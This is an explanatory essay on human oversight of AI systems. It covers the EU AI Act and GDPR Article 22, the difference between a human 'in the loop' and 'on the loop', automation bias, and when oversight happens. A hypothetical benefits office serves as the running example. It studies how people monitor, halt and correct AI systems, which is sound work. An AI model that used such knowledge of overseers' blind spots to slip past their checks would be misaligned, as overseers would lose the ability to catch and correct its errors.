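# Human oversight of AI: what it involves, when it happens and who does it

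## What is human oversight of AI, and why ask what, when and who?

Human oversight of AI is the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce its risks. Each of these people is an overseer, and a system's overseers together are its oversight personnel. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk.

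Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that human overseers are supposed to make AI systems more accurate and safer, uphold human values and build trust in the technology. He adds that, according to empirical research, people do this work unreliably, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

It is less clear what the work consists of. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose human oversight as a safeguard typically do not specify what it should entail. Some writers also stretch the phrase to cover design reviews, audits or the governance of a whole organisation. "A human oversees the system" can therefore describe very different arrangements.

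### Four overseers for one benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office has bought an AI system that decides 2,000 claims a day. The system wrongly refuses 1% of them and gets the rest right, so 20 people a day are denied money they are entitled to. The director assures the public that a human oversees the system.

The human could be a clerk who signs each letter before it goes out, with no decision taking effect until she signs. If she works alone for eight hours, she has a little over 14 seconds per letter. If checking a file properly takes five minutes, the office needs about 21 clerks, and the director may question whether the system was worth buying.

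The director may instead mean a supervisor who doesn't read the letters but can halt the system. Halting it stops the correct decisions along with the wrong ones, so she needs a good reason to do it, and a steady 20 wrongful refusals among 2,000 decisions will hardly give her one. She is most useful when a faulty update makes the system refuse everybody.

An engineer may instead check monthly statistics. In a month of 20 working days, the system makes 40,000 decisions, including 400 wrongful refusals, before she looks at the statistics. She may then find a pattern that no one reading single letters could see, such as the system refusing claimants from one district twice as often as claimants from the next. But a count of refusals does not distinguish wrongful refusals from rightful ones.

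Finally, an auditor could review complaints. If one in four wrongly refused claimants complains, he sees only five of each day's 20 errors, perhaps weeks after the rent was due. He can have the money paid out, but only after the claimant has gone without it.

The company that sold the system to the office is the provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. (The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human oversight* relies on a legal definition of deployer that excludes personal, non-professional use.) A user is anyone who works with the system or whom it serves, such as a caseworker who looks up its decisions or a claimant who applies through its online form. The claimant is also an affected person, someone about whom others use the system's output.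 A user may also be an overseer.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the Act makes the provider legally responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the deployer for organising the people who oversee it.

### What depends on the answers

Whether the clerk, the supervisor, the engineer or the auditor is chosen determines which of the 20 daily errors anyone can still stop and what counts as compliance. An inspector who wants to verify the director's claim can use checklists or empirical tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which require a lot of resources because people oversee AI systems in such diverse contexts.

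In the benefits office, an inspector with a checklist could confirm within an hour that a trained clerk with a job description signs the letters. To test her oversight empirically, the inspector might add 50 files with known errors to her pile and count how many she catches. That test would be useless for the supervisor, for whom the inspector would have to stage a malfunction and time the halt. Inspectors can design the right test only after someone has specified what the overseer does and when. Where the rules leave this open, a deployer can satisfy them on paper. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the AI Act and two other EU laws could produce human involvement that looks like oversight but lacks its substance.

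Human oversight also affects who is blamed when a system fails. In 2018 an automated Uber test car struck and killed a person with a bicycle, whom it had failed to recognise. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the case as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that folds up in a crash, the human operator absorbs the responsibility for a larger system's failure, whether or not the operator could have prevented it. The same paper describes a nurse who is blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous recommendation because catching it has become her job. The clerk with 14 seconds per letter is in a similar position. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do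 so.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how overseers assign responsibility, in which 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, but an AI system left participants with six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. The groups did not differ in how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be, even though one group had only a single option. These are perceptions in a simulation, and a court may judge responsibility differently, but the result gives little reason to expect that responsibility automatically shifts to the developer when an overseer has fewer options.

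### The older problem of supervising automation

People found it difficult to watch over machines that had taken over their work long before current AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, with special attention to "supervisory control", in which a person directs a partly autonomous machine without steering it from moment to moment. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions, summarised by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening take place while the machine is running.

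By the early 1980s such jobs were common in industry. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known analysis of why this combination fails. It draws mainly on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them, but still leaves them every task the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, often the hardest ones, and little support for any of them.

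One of these duties, taking over when something goes wrong, requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth actions, but after months of only monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. Bainbridge also pointed out that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because the process is usually already behaving abnormally. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

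The other duty, monitoring, is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deepest objection was that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to verify that it decides well. She called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear on what basis a human could correct the computer's decision. At most, the operator can judge more generally whether the decisions seem acceptable.

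She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

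Much of this carries over to the benefits office. The first clerks there will be former caseworkers who have decided thousands of claims themselves, but their successors will have decided none. The vigilance experiments fit less closely, since the clerk works through a stream of files rather than watching a quiet display, but wrongful refusals are rare among her files and nothing marks them out. Bainbridge's most fundamental objection applies only in part. If the office bought the system to save time, and not because it decides claims better than a caseworker, a caseworker with enough time can still correct it.

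Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Researchers documented it early in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that it predates AI and is hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact. Unlike a lapse of attention after a long shift, it can affect a well-rested, conscientious clerk. If she signs everything unread, she is right 99% of the time, and she may not learn of her mistakes because wrongly refused claimants complain to someone else.

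In *Ironies of Automation*, a much later article that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch credits her with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents, and considers them still unresolved. AI adds further difficulties. Gaube and colleagues point to the scale and opacity of today's systems and to changes in their performance over time. AI agents carry out long chains of actions by themselves, and Baum and colleagues argue that having a human check each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

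### How the questions came to be separated

Researchers on automation studied how well a given operator could do a given job. Who should do the job, and at what stage, became separate questions once governments began to discuss rules. People debating autonomous weapons took up these questions early. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, divided "human control" into four parameters: who is in control, what is under control, when people exercise control and how. Those in control could be the operator, the commander in charge of the attack or people elsewhere in the chain of command.

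For AI in general, the questions of what, when and who come from a legal article, *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*. In it, Enqvist (2023) examined what is subject to oversight under the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, when oversight takes place and who carries it out, and found gaps in the proposal's answers.

Two years later, there was still no shared definition. In the summer of 2025, about thirty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on the problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as monitoring and intervening to mitigate risks, typically while the system is running. It also records that the term had come to cover many other activities. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's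 list included human approval of each output, a stop button and the re-examination of contested decisions. She sorted these activities by whether they take place during use or afterwards, with technical design decisions supporting them beforehand. One working group used the phrase "old human factors wine in a new bottle" for the problems of attention, workload and bias, which were already familiar.

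Boulanin and colleagues, and later Enqvist, used "what" to mean the thing under control or oversight, whether a weapon, an attack or an AI system. Gaube and colleagues, whose later paper grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, instead ask which activities oversight requires and who is qualified to carry them out. The change matters in the benefits office, where everyone agrees which system is to be overseen, but it is unclear whether signing 2,000 letters a day counts as overseeing it.

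## What does an overseer do, and is approving every decision oversight?

Researchers largely agree that overseers monitor and intervene to reduce risk, but they disagree about how much else belongs to the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's behaviour or its consequences. The overseer might interrupt the system, reverse a faulty decision or adjust parameters to improve the results. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight but accept that it may serve others, such as accuracy or accountability.

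Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has assigned these people to the work and trained them for it. Under this definition, a caseworker in the benefits office who happens to notice an odd refusal and mentions it to a colleague is not an overseer.

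The definitions differ slightly on whether someone who can only watch is an overseer. Sterz and colleagues write that an overseer "typically" has authority, so a powerless observer could still be one. They would call her oversight ineffective, as they would that of someone whose stop button is broken. Gaube and colleagues treat intervening as part of oversight, so a person who can never intervene isn't overseeing.

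The larger disagreement is about engineers. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may also monitor the system's performance or make engineering decisions, but they don't count these tasks as human oversight. Gaube and colleagues count both. They use "systemic oversight" to describe a developer tracking a model's behaviour over many cases and retraining it once its performance drifts. They distinguish this from real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs before they cause harm, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. The benefits office's engineer, who searches monthly statistics for patterns, is therefore an overseer for Gaube and colleagues but probably not for Sterz and colleagues.

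Sterz and colleagues count adjusting parameters as oversight but not engineering, and they give no reason for excluding it, so it is hard to say exactly where they draw the line. They concede that they did not discuss the concept of oversight in much detail, and that their paper helps more with judging whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight. Two of them, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, later worked on the framework by Gaube and colleagues, so its wider scope may reflect a change of mind.

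There is a good argument for the wider scope. A pattern such as the uneven refusals between districts shows up only in the statistics, and only someone who can change the system can stop it from happening again. But "oversight" could then be applied too broadly, to all maintenance. The stated goal limits this somewhat. An engineer who studies the same statistics to keep computing costs down is not overseeing the system, because she is not trying to reduce its risks and nobody has assigned her to do so.

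Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's list of forms of human involvement, which Langer and colleagues record in their Dagstuhl report, covers much more than either definition. She includes whatever contributes to any of several purposes, including human autonomy, accountability and addressing risk. Her list includes approving each output, monitoring all outputs or only samples, and deciding that an AI system will only support human decisions. The last of these is a choice about how to divide up the work. She points out that the AI Act's concept of oversight is much narrower.

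Neither definition includes training or interface design. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, which included Lauber-Rönsberg, Baum, Langer and Johann Laux, concluded that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight but enable it to be effective. A trainer or interface designer does not watch the running system or step in when it goes wrong, but affects how well someone else can. For example, Sterz and colleagues note that people who have seen system errors in training can become better at spotting them on the real system, and that software that sets aside obviously sound outputs leaves overseers fewer cases to review.

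Distinguishing the two is useful in practice. If the benefits office tells an inspector that it has paid for a training course and a dashboard, she still needs to find out who looks at the dashboard and what that person can do about a problem.

### What overseers watch

The most familiar kind of monitoring is checking a single output. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist reads an AI-generated report on one patient's scan and looks for findings the system has missed or invented. A clinical safety officer in the same hospital follows summaries of many reports and may notice that the system is missing more haemorrhages than it did last year.

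Some AI systems produce conversations, which are harder to check because there is no decision to approve and a worrying conversation may consist of answers that each look harmless. The person talking to the chatbot doesn't count as its overseer. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed AI coaches and psychotherapy chatbots, and imagined a control room from which staff could follow patients' conversations and step in. Parents might do this for AI that their children use. Gaube and colleagues add that having someone else listen in on conversations about health raises a privacy problem.

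*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports on a real case of this kind, a three-month study in which tutors reviewed logs of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The student has already read a bad answer by the time a tutor sees it, so the feedback can only improve later answers unless the tutor also contacts the student.

Overseers are looking for something that may not be there, whatever they watch. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, psychologists' term for picking out a signal from background noise. The overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. This works only if the cues are available and she notices them and interprets them correctly.

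Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses a claim because it misread a medical certificate. If the clerk's screen shows only the system's summary, she cannot find the error however carefully she works. If the certificate is on page nine of a scanned file, she could find the error, but probably not in 14 seconds. And if she reads the certificate but doesn't know that this kind extends a claim, she will still sign the refusal.

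Overseers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones when errors are rare. Suppose the clerk recognises 16 of the day's 20 wrongful refusals, but also mistakes 5% of the 1,980 correct decisions for errors. She then flags 115 decisions, 99 of which are correct. If a flag only sends the file to a colleague, the office has 115 files to recheck. If the clerk overturns the decisions herself, the day ends with 103 wrong decisions instead of 20.

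This is why catching errors is not enough for synergy, the most demanding kind of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe. In synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, well enough that the human and the AI system together do better than either would alone. The less demanding standards are that a human can take over when the system fails, and that a human can identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.

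### What they can do about it

In Gaube and colleagues' account, an overseer who notices a problem assesses the risk and then decides how to respond before acting. The overseer may decide to do nothing, or to correct an output, halt the process, flag the case or pass it to someone with more authority.

Other interventions affect more than one case. In the hospital example, a governance committee may restrict the AI system to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead may suspend its use for the conditions it gets wrong and report the problem to the vendor, and developers may retrain or redesign the system. An overseer may also leave the system as it is and change the work around it, for example by giving staff more time per case.

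The feasible interventions depend on the setting. Gaube and colleagues also apply their framework to air traffic control, where AI tools predict flight paths and suggest how to avoid collisions. Supervisors can't halt everything, because aircraft can't pause in mid-air, but they can disable a malfunctioning tool while controllers keep guiding traffic without it. If one controller is overloaded, supervisors can split the sector of airspace to share out the work.

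Intervening is easier for the benefits office because a letter can wait overnight, although a claimant who is short of money may not be able to. A clerk who corrects one refusal helps that claimant but leaves the fault in the system. If the provider retrains the system, the system may treat future claimants correctly, but retraining doesn't pay claimants it has already refused. The office could also restrict the system to simple claims and return the rest to caseworkers, but it would lose part of the saving it bought the system for. An overseer who has found a pattern of wrongful refusals will usually need several of these interventions at once, and probably several people to carry them out.

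### The gate and the switch

Approving a decision is harder to classify. The clerk who signs each letter sees an output and can refuse to sign it, which looks like monitoring and intervening. But the office has also arranged its work so that no letter can go out without her signature, which makes her part of the process she is supposed to watch.

Laux had already separated two roles in his 2023 article. He called a human's involvement constitutive if it could change the first decision, as when a doctor weighs up an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment, or a content moderator at Meta decides whether a post stays online. People who review or audit decisions, or hear appeals, have a corrective role because they are involved only after the first decision. His example was Meta's Oversight Board, which in 2022 restored a Facebook post that the company's partly automated system had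 removed. At that time, Laux regarded both roles as oversight, of the first and second degree respectively.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sharpens the distinction and uses it to define two common phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop". In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission had explained that a human in the loop takes part in every decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system's overall operation. In practice, people use "in the loop" for almost anything. Baum and Laux mention an annotator who repeatedly labels training examples at a learning system's request, and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The system cannot get its labels without the annotator, but the recommendation may well take effect without the manager.

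They define a person as being in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. Being consulted is not enough. A caseworker who comments on every claim is not in the loop if the system can decide the claim without her comment.

A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, change or override a decision, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch. The supervisor in the benefits office, who doesn't read letters but can halt the system, is on the loop.

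The causal test reclassifies some people. In 2023 Laux observed that a developer who sets the threshold at which a driverless car brakes influences what the car does, and he was inclined to treat such a developer as a first-degree overseer in some cases. Under the new definitions, someone who adjusts that threshold over the car's working life is on the loop, because the car brakes without waiting for her.

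Baum and Laux also apply the test to the levels-of-automation scale, which researchers use to rank systems by how much authority the machine has. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's influential 2000 version, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves" at level 5 and "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" at level 6. Baum and Laux consider this a change of kind, from the human as a gate to the human as a switch, although on the scale it is just one more small increase in the machine's authority.

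The difference is clear when the clerk is off sick. If every letter needs her signature, all 2,000 stay in the tray. The 20 wrongful refusals don't reach anyone, but neither do the 1,980 correct decisions, including the payments. If letters instead go out at five o'clock unless she pulls them, all 2,000 go out, including the 20 wrongful refusals.

Approving every decision and intervening only in some may feel identical to an overseer at her desk. She has the same files and the same 14 seconds for each, and a refusal goes unsent whether she declines to sign it or pulls it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that once a person "on the loop", who can intervene but doesn't have to approve, changes a decision, that outcome depends on her as much as it would if her approval were required. But she is necessary only for the decisions she changes, whereas an overseer who must approve is necessary for all of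 them.

Doing nothing therefore means something different in each job. If the clerk's endorsement is mandatory, she is a gate, however routine the endorsement has become. If it is optional and she reads a letter and lets it go out, her reading has no causal effect on that letter. Baum and Laux still don't regard her reading as idle, because she would have stopped the letter if it had been wrong.

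Their distinction is sometimes hard to apply. They classify review as on-the-loop when an office releases decisions only after someone has gone through the whole batch. But if the batch waits for the reviewer, she seems to be a gate by their own definition. She is clearly a switch only if the batch goes out at a fixed time whether or not she has finished.

### What data protection law makes of a signature

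Whether a human has to approve a decision can matter legally. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but that person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Many lawyers read the article as requiring a human in the loop.

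Laux reports that critics consider this protection weak, because organisations seldom leave humans out of a decision entirely. If a university lets an AI system recommend applicants and an employee makes the final choice, Article 22 may not apply, even if she follows every recommendation. An organisation might then employ people merely to rubber-stamp the system's decisions. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 with joint guidance, which states that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and that the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

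People can lose the specific rights of Article 22 of the GDPR once a human has taken part in the decision, but the regulation's other rules on personal data still apply. *Humanwashing* (2026) overstates the loss when it suggests that people then have no GDPR protection at all.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. It does not grant or refuse loans itself, but the court held that calculating a score can already be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding on the loan. In that case, the automated decision has already taken place before a bank employee signs the refusal, even if the loan cannot be refused without her signature.

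A claimant whom the benefits office has refused could similarly argue that the system made the decision before the clerk saw it, because a clerk with 14 seconds per letter can do little except follow the system. SCHUFA involved two separate companies, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to an office that runs the system and signs the letters itself.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a clerk who signs decisions without reading them would satisfy it. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better than the human approval of each decision that Article 22 appears to require.

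Baum and Laux may be right, but they are comparing a good switch with a bad gate. The contrast is also weaker in practice than on paper, since under both the authorities' guidance and the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 requires more than a human's presence. They mention SCHUFA only in a footnote, where they leave open what legally counts as a decision.

The two laws also do not replace each other. If the benefits office relies on its supervisor alone, the system makes 2,000 solely automated decisions a day, and Article 22 may apply to them however well she does her job. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise conclude, in light of SCHUFA, that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions as the GDPR defines them.

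### Does the clerk who approves also oversee?

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, is in a position to do so, and can thereby substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They claim that oversight always implies a role on the loop, meaning that a person acting as an overseer is never needed to produce the decisions. Signing every letter therefore does not make the clerk an overseer.

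Many writers on oversight use the word differently. In a technical report, two international standards bodies, the ISO and the IEC, call for high-risk AI systems to have a qualified human in the loop who authorises automated decisions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes humans in the loop and on the loop as complementary ways to provide real-time oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), human oversight includes validating a system's behaviour, and having a human in the loop is a common way to achieve it. The same paper traces part of this idea to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which the human's job was to authorise consequential actions. AI agents now similarly ask their users for approval.

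Even Gaube and colleagues, who include both Baum and Laux, don't follow the stricter usage throughout. In their air traffic control example, every decision by a controller to accept or override an AI suggestion counts as oversight. Different teams wrote the examples and the group chose not to make them consistent, so this may not be everyone's considered view. But their main text also describes a radiologist as taking part in real-time oversight when she overrides a diagnostic system's output.

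Baum and Laux reply that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without exercising any judgement, meets the definition of a human in the loop but doesn't reduce risk. They support this with experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who gave people algorithmic risk assessments to help them decide. The assessments systematically changed people's decisions and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though people formally had the last word.

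The reply shows that approval is not sufficient for oversight, but not that approving a decision can never be oversight. A switch can be just as useless, because a supervisor who has stopped looking at her screen does not reduce risk either. This is why Baum and Laux require preparation as well as a position on the loop.

They also describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The system raises alerts by itself, and she can override its priorities. After long use, however, her own sense of which patients are in danger comes from its predictions. She is on the loop, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system she is meant to correct.

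A fairer test of their claim is a clerk who does the job well. Suppose the office hires the 21 clerks it needs to spend five minutes on each file, trains them and lets them change any decision. Suppose also that, by monitoring and intervening, they reduce the number of people wrongly refused from 20 a day to five without changing any correct decisions. These clerks appear to satisfy every condition in Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, even though no letter can leave the office until they approve it.

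Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles, and would answer that the clerks are gates when they sign and overseers when they correct. Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the process in question. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Similarly, the clerks are in the loop of the process that produces letters, but the system produces its proposed decisions without them, and they correct the results.

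This answer makes the claim easier to defend but less striking. Almost any approval that involves real checking can count as correcting the system's proposal, so the claim now excludes little except approvals given without checking. The claim also depends on a choice of words, because the definition of an overseer doesn't require her to stand outside the process. Baum and Laux add this requirement to the meaning of oversight, and they say openly that they are proposing a usage, not reporting the existing one.

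They have a better reason for the proposal than the meaning of the word. Someone the process can't run without has an interest in keeping it running. If the office's manager tracks how many letters the clerk signs, each letter she holds back counts against her. Nobody relies on the supervisor to get the post out, so she is freer to object. This is a reason to have a second person watch the clerks, but hardly a reason to deny that careful clerks oversee anything.

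The remaining dispute is whether a clerk who signs without checking counts as an overseer. Sterz and colleagues separate oversight from effective oversight, so in their terms she could be an ineffective overseer. For Baum and Laux, she is not an overseer. The choice of usage affects how to judge the director's public assurance that a human oversees the system. On the broader usage, the assurance is true but misleading, and a critic has to prove that the oversight is ineffective, whereas on Baum and Laux's usage it is false until the director can point to more than the signatures.

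On either usage, the office would have to look at what the clerk does with the files. It could start by counting the letters she has held back. At the system's error rate, a clerk who caught every error would hold back about 20 a day. If she has held back none in a month of 20 working days, she has approved about 400 wrongful refusals.

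## When does oversight take place: at design, during use or in hindsight?

A benefits office that counts the refusal letters its clerk held back last month is checking her work in hindsight. The count may show that she has stopped reading the files, but by then the other letters have gone out. A colleague checking alongside her could have stopped some of the wrongful refusals, and a designer might have prevented others by putting the medical certificate on her screen.

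Researchers often divide opportunities for oversight into three periods. Design time is when people build or configure a system, run time is when it operates, and inspection time is when people review what it has done. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses this division, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg did at the Dagstuhl seminar.

At design time, people can influence every future decision but have only test cases to go by. The benefits system's designers choose which claims it may decide, how high its confidence must be before it refuses one, and what the clerk sees. At run time, the clerk can see a real claim and change the decision, but only if someone has built a way to hold the letter back. At inspection time, a reviewer can compare thousands of decisions and look up which refusals were reversed on appeal. The decisions have already affected those claimants by then, so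 the reviewer can only compensate them and change the system for future claimants.

Choices at design time therefore limit what people can do later. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare system processing a claim from someone whose income records contradict the income she declared. Ideally, the system alerts a caseworker and hands the claim over. If nobody has built this handover, the caseworker never learns that the claim needed human review. Similarly, an auditor can reconstruct a decision only from what the designers chose to record.

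### Does oversight belong to every stage?

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a broad view of when oversight happens. It recommends human judgement during design, in real-time monitoring and in audits after the decision. It also accepts that oversight itself can take place before a system is deployed.

One argument for oversight at the design stage is that people overseeing a system in use often cannot make up for its poor design. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or a sufficient understanding of the system to challenge it. An organisation that relies on users to catch errors may also test its system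 less thoroughly. Oversight during use can also come too late. If a system picks out people for the police to arrest and search, an officer may release someone after a closer look, but only after the arrest.

Even so, the European Data Protection Supervisor considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Its paper concentrates on that stage, which in practice brings it close to the narrow view that oversight proper happens at run time. On that view, designers make oversight possible but don't carry it out. Langer and colleagues define oversight as "typically at runtime", and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* covers only run time because policies and laws increasingly require oversight there.

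Both sides can agree that the office should test the system before buying it, and disagree only about whether to call the test oversight. The narrow usage has a practical advantage, because under the broad one the director could describe a test from two years ago as human oversight of today's letters, even if nobody has looked at the system since. But the broad usage helps the office remember that a wrongful refusal may be easiest to prevent before the first claim arrives.

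### Control before, oversight after

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" in almost the opposite way. They draw on research about company boards to distinguish control, the power to start, limit or stop an activity, from oversight, the work of watching what others do. In their account, control is operational and takes place before or during a system's use, while oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place afterwards. They use "supervision" for both.

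They also distinguish the two by purpose. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight often serves to detect them, repair the damage or give an organisation a reason to prevent the next one. Overseers who want to prevent a failure themselves need a control to do so.

This usage clashes with the others in several places, as some activities around the benefits system show:

| Activity | Broad usage | Narrow usage | Manheim and Homewood |
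|---|---|---|---|
| The provider limits the claims the system may decide before launch | Can be oversight | Makes oversight possible | Control |
| Experts try to provoke dangerous failures before launch (red-teaming) | Can be oversight | Makes oversight possible | Oversight |
| The supervisor halts the running system | Oversight | Oversight | Control |
| The auditor reviews refusals afterwards | Oversight | Usually not oversight | Oversight |

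The supervisor's case is the most confusing because most writers treat stopping a running system as the standard example of oversight, while Manheim and Homewood call it control. They don't separate the two strictly by timing either, since their "active oversight" includes people who monitor a system in real time and use what they notice to trigger a control. The supervisor is then overseeing the system while she watches it and controlling it when she presses the button.

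They admit that the classification can depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. In their example, an automated production line makes goods and a human inspector rejects the faulty ones. Her work and its timing are the same wherever the boundary falls. If the system includes both the line and the inspector, it has a human in the loop and her rejections are control. If the system is only the line, she checks its products after it has made them, which is oversight. They leave the choice of boundary to management but maintain that it matters, because it can affect how the organisation manages the system.

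In the benefits office, the distinction between oversight and control is most useful when applied to the engineer. If she discovers that the system treats two districts differently, but she cannot change it and nobody will act on her report, she has oversight without control. Calling both activities "oversight" can hide the fact that she cannot get the problem fixed.

### The provider's clock and the deployer's

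Whether something happens during use or afterwards also depends on whose use it is. Baum and Laux give the provider and the deployer separate timelines. The provider's run time lasts from the system's first deployment until its retirement, and the provider remains responsible for design and updates throughout. The deployer's run time covers only the periods when the system is processing cases in the deployer's own setting. The deployer configures the system before these periods and reviews it afterwards, all within the provider's run time.

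Suppose the provider launches the benefits system in January and withdraws it five years later. The office sets its thresholds in March and starts sending letters in April. At the end of April, the engineer studies the month's decisions, and in May the office adjusts the thresholds before continuing. For the office, her study belongs to inspection time and the adjustment to design time, but for the provider both belong to run time because the system is in service throughout.

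The narrow position, that oversight happens at run time, can therefore include the engineer. Her work falls outside run time for the office, but for the provider she is studying a system in operation, and her findings can still change what it does next. A requirement for oversight "at run time" has to specify whose run time is meant.

### Before the letter takes effect

Within this nested timeline, Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of involvement for people on the loop, who can change a process that would otherwise run without them.

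In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system as it works and can intervene immediately. In the asynchronous mode, she reviews it periodically, for example through daily logs or weekly audits, and her changes affect its future behaviour. In the anticipatory mode, she sets limits before the system operates, and it can act only within them.

The first two differ in whether someone can intervene before a particular output takes effect. The time elapsed does not matter in itself. If an office releases decisions only after someone has reviewed the whole batch, Baum and Laux call the review "synchronous with latency", even though the reviewer may look at a decision hours after the system made it.

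The timing of the review affects how many wrongful refusals the benefits office sends. If the letters go out daily and a reviewer looks at them after five working days, 100 wrongful refusals have already been sent, and she is too late to stop any of them even if she recognises every one. If she instead checks each day's letters before the office posts them, she can stop every wrongful refusal she recognises. If she recognises only 16 of that day's 20, four still go out.

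Properly checking all 2,000 files before sending any letters takes about 21 clerks and delays the correct payments too. All the system's errors are wrongful refusals, so the office could hold only the refusals. If the system refuses 300 claims a day, 20 of them wrongly, the office could send the other 1,700 letters at once. At five minutes per file, checking the refusals takes 25 hours of work, or just over three full-time clerks. The office would miss wrongful approvals if the system began to make them, so someone would still have to check a sample of approvals from time to time.

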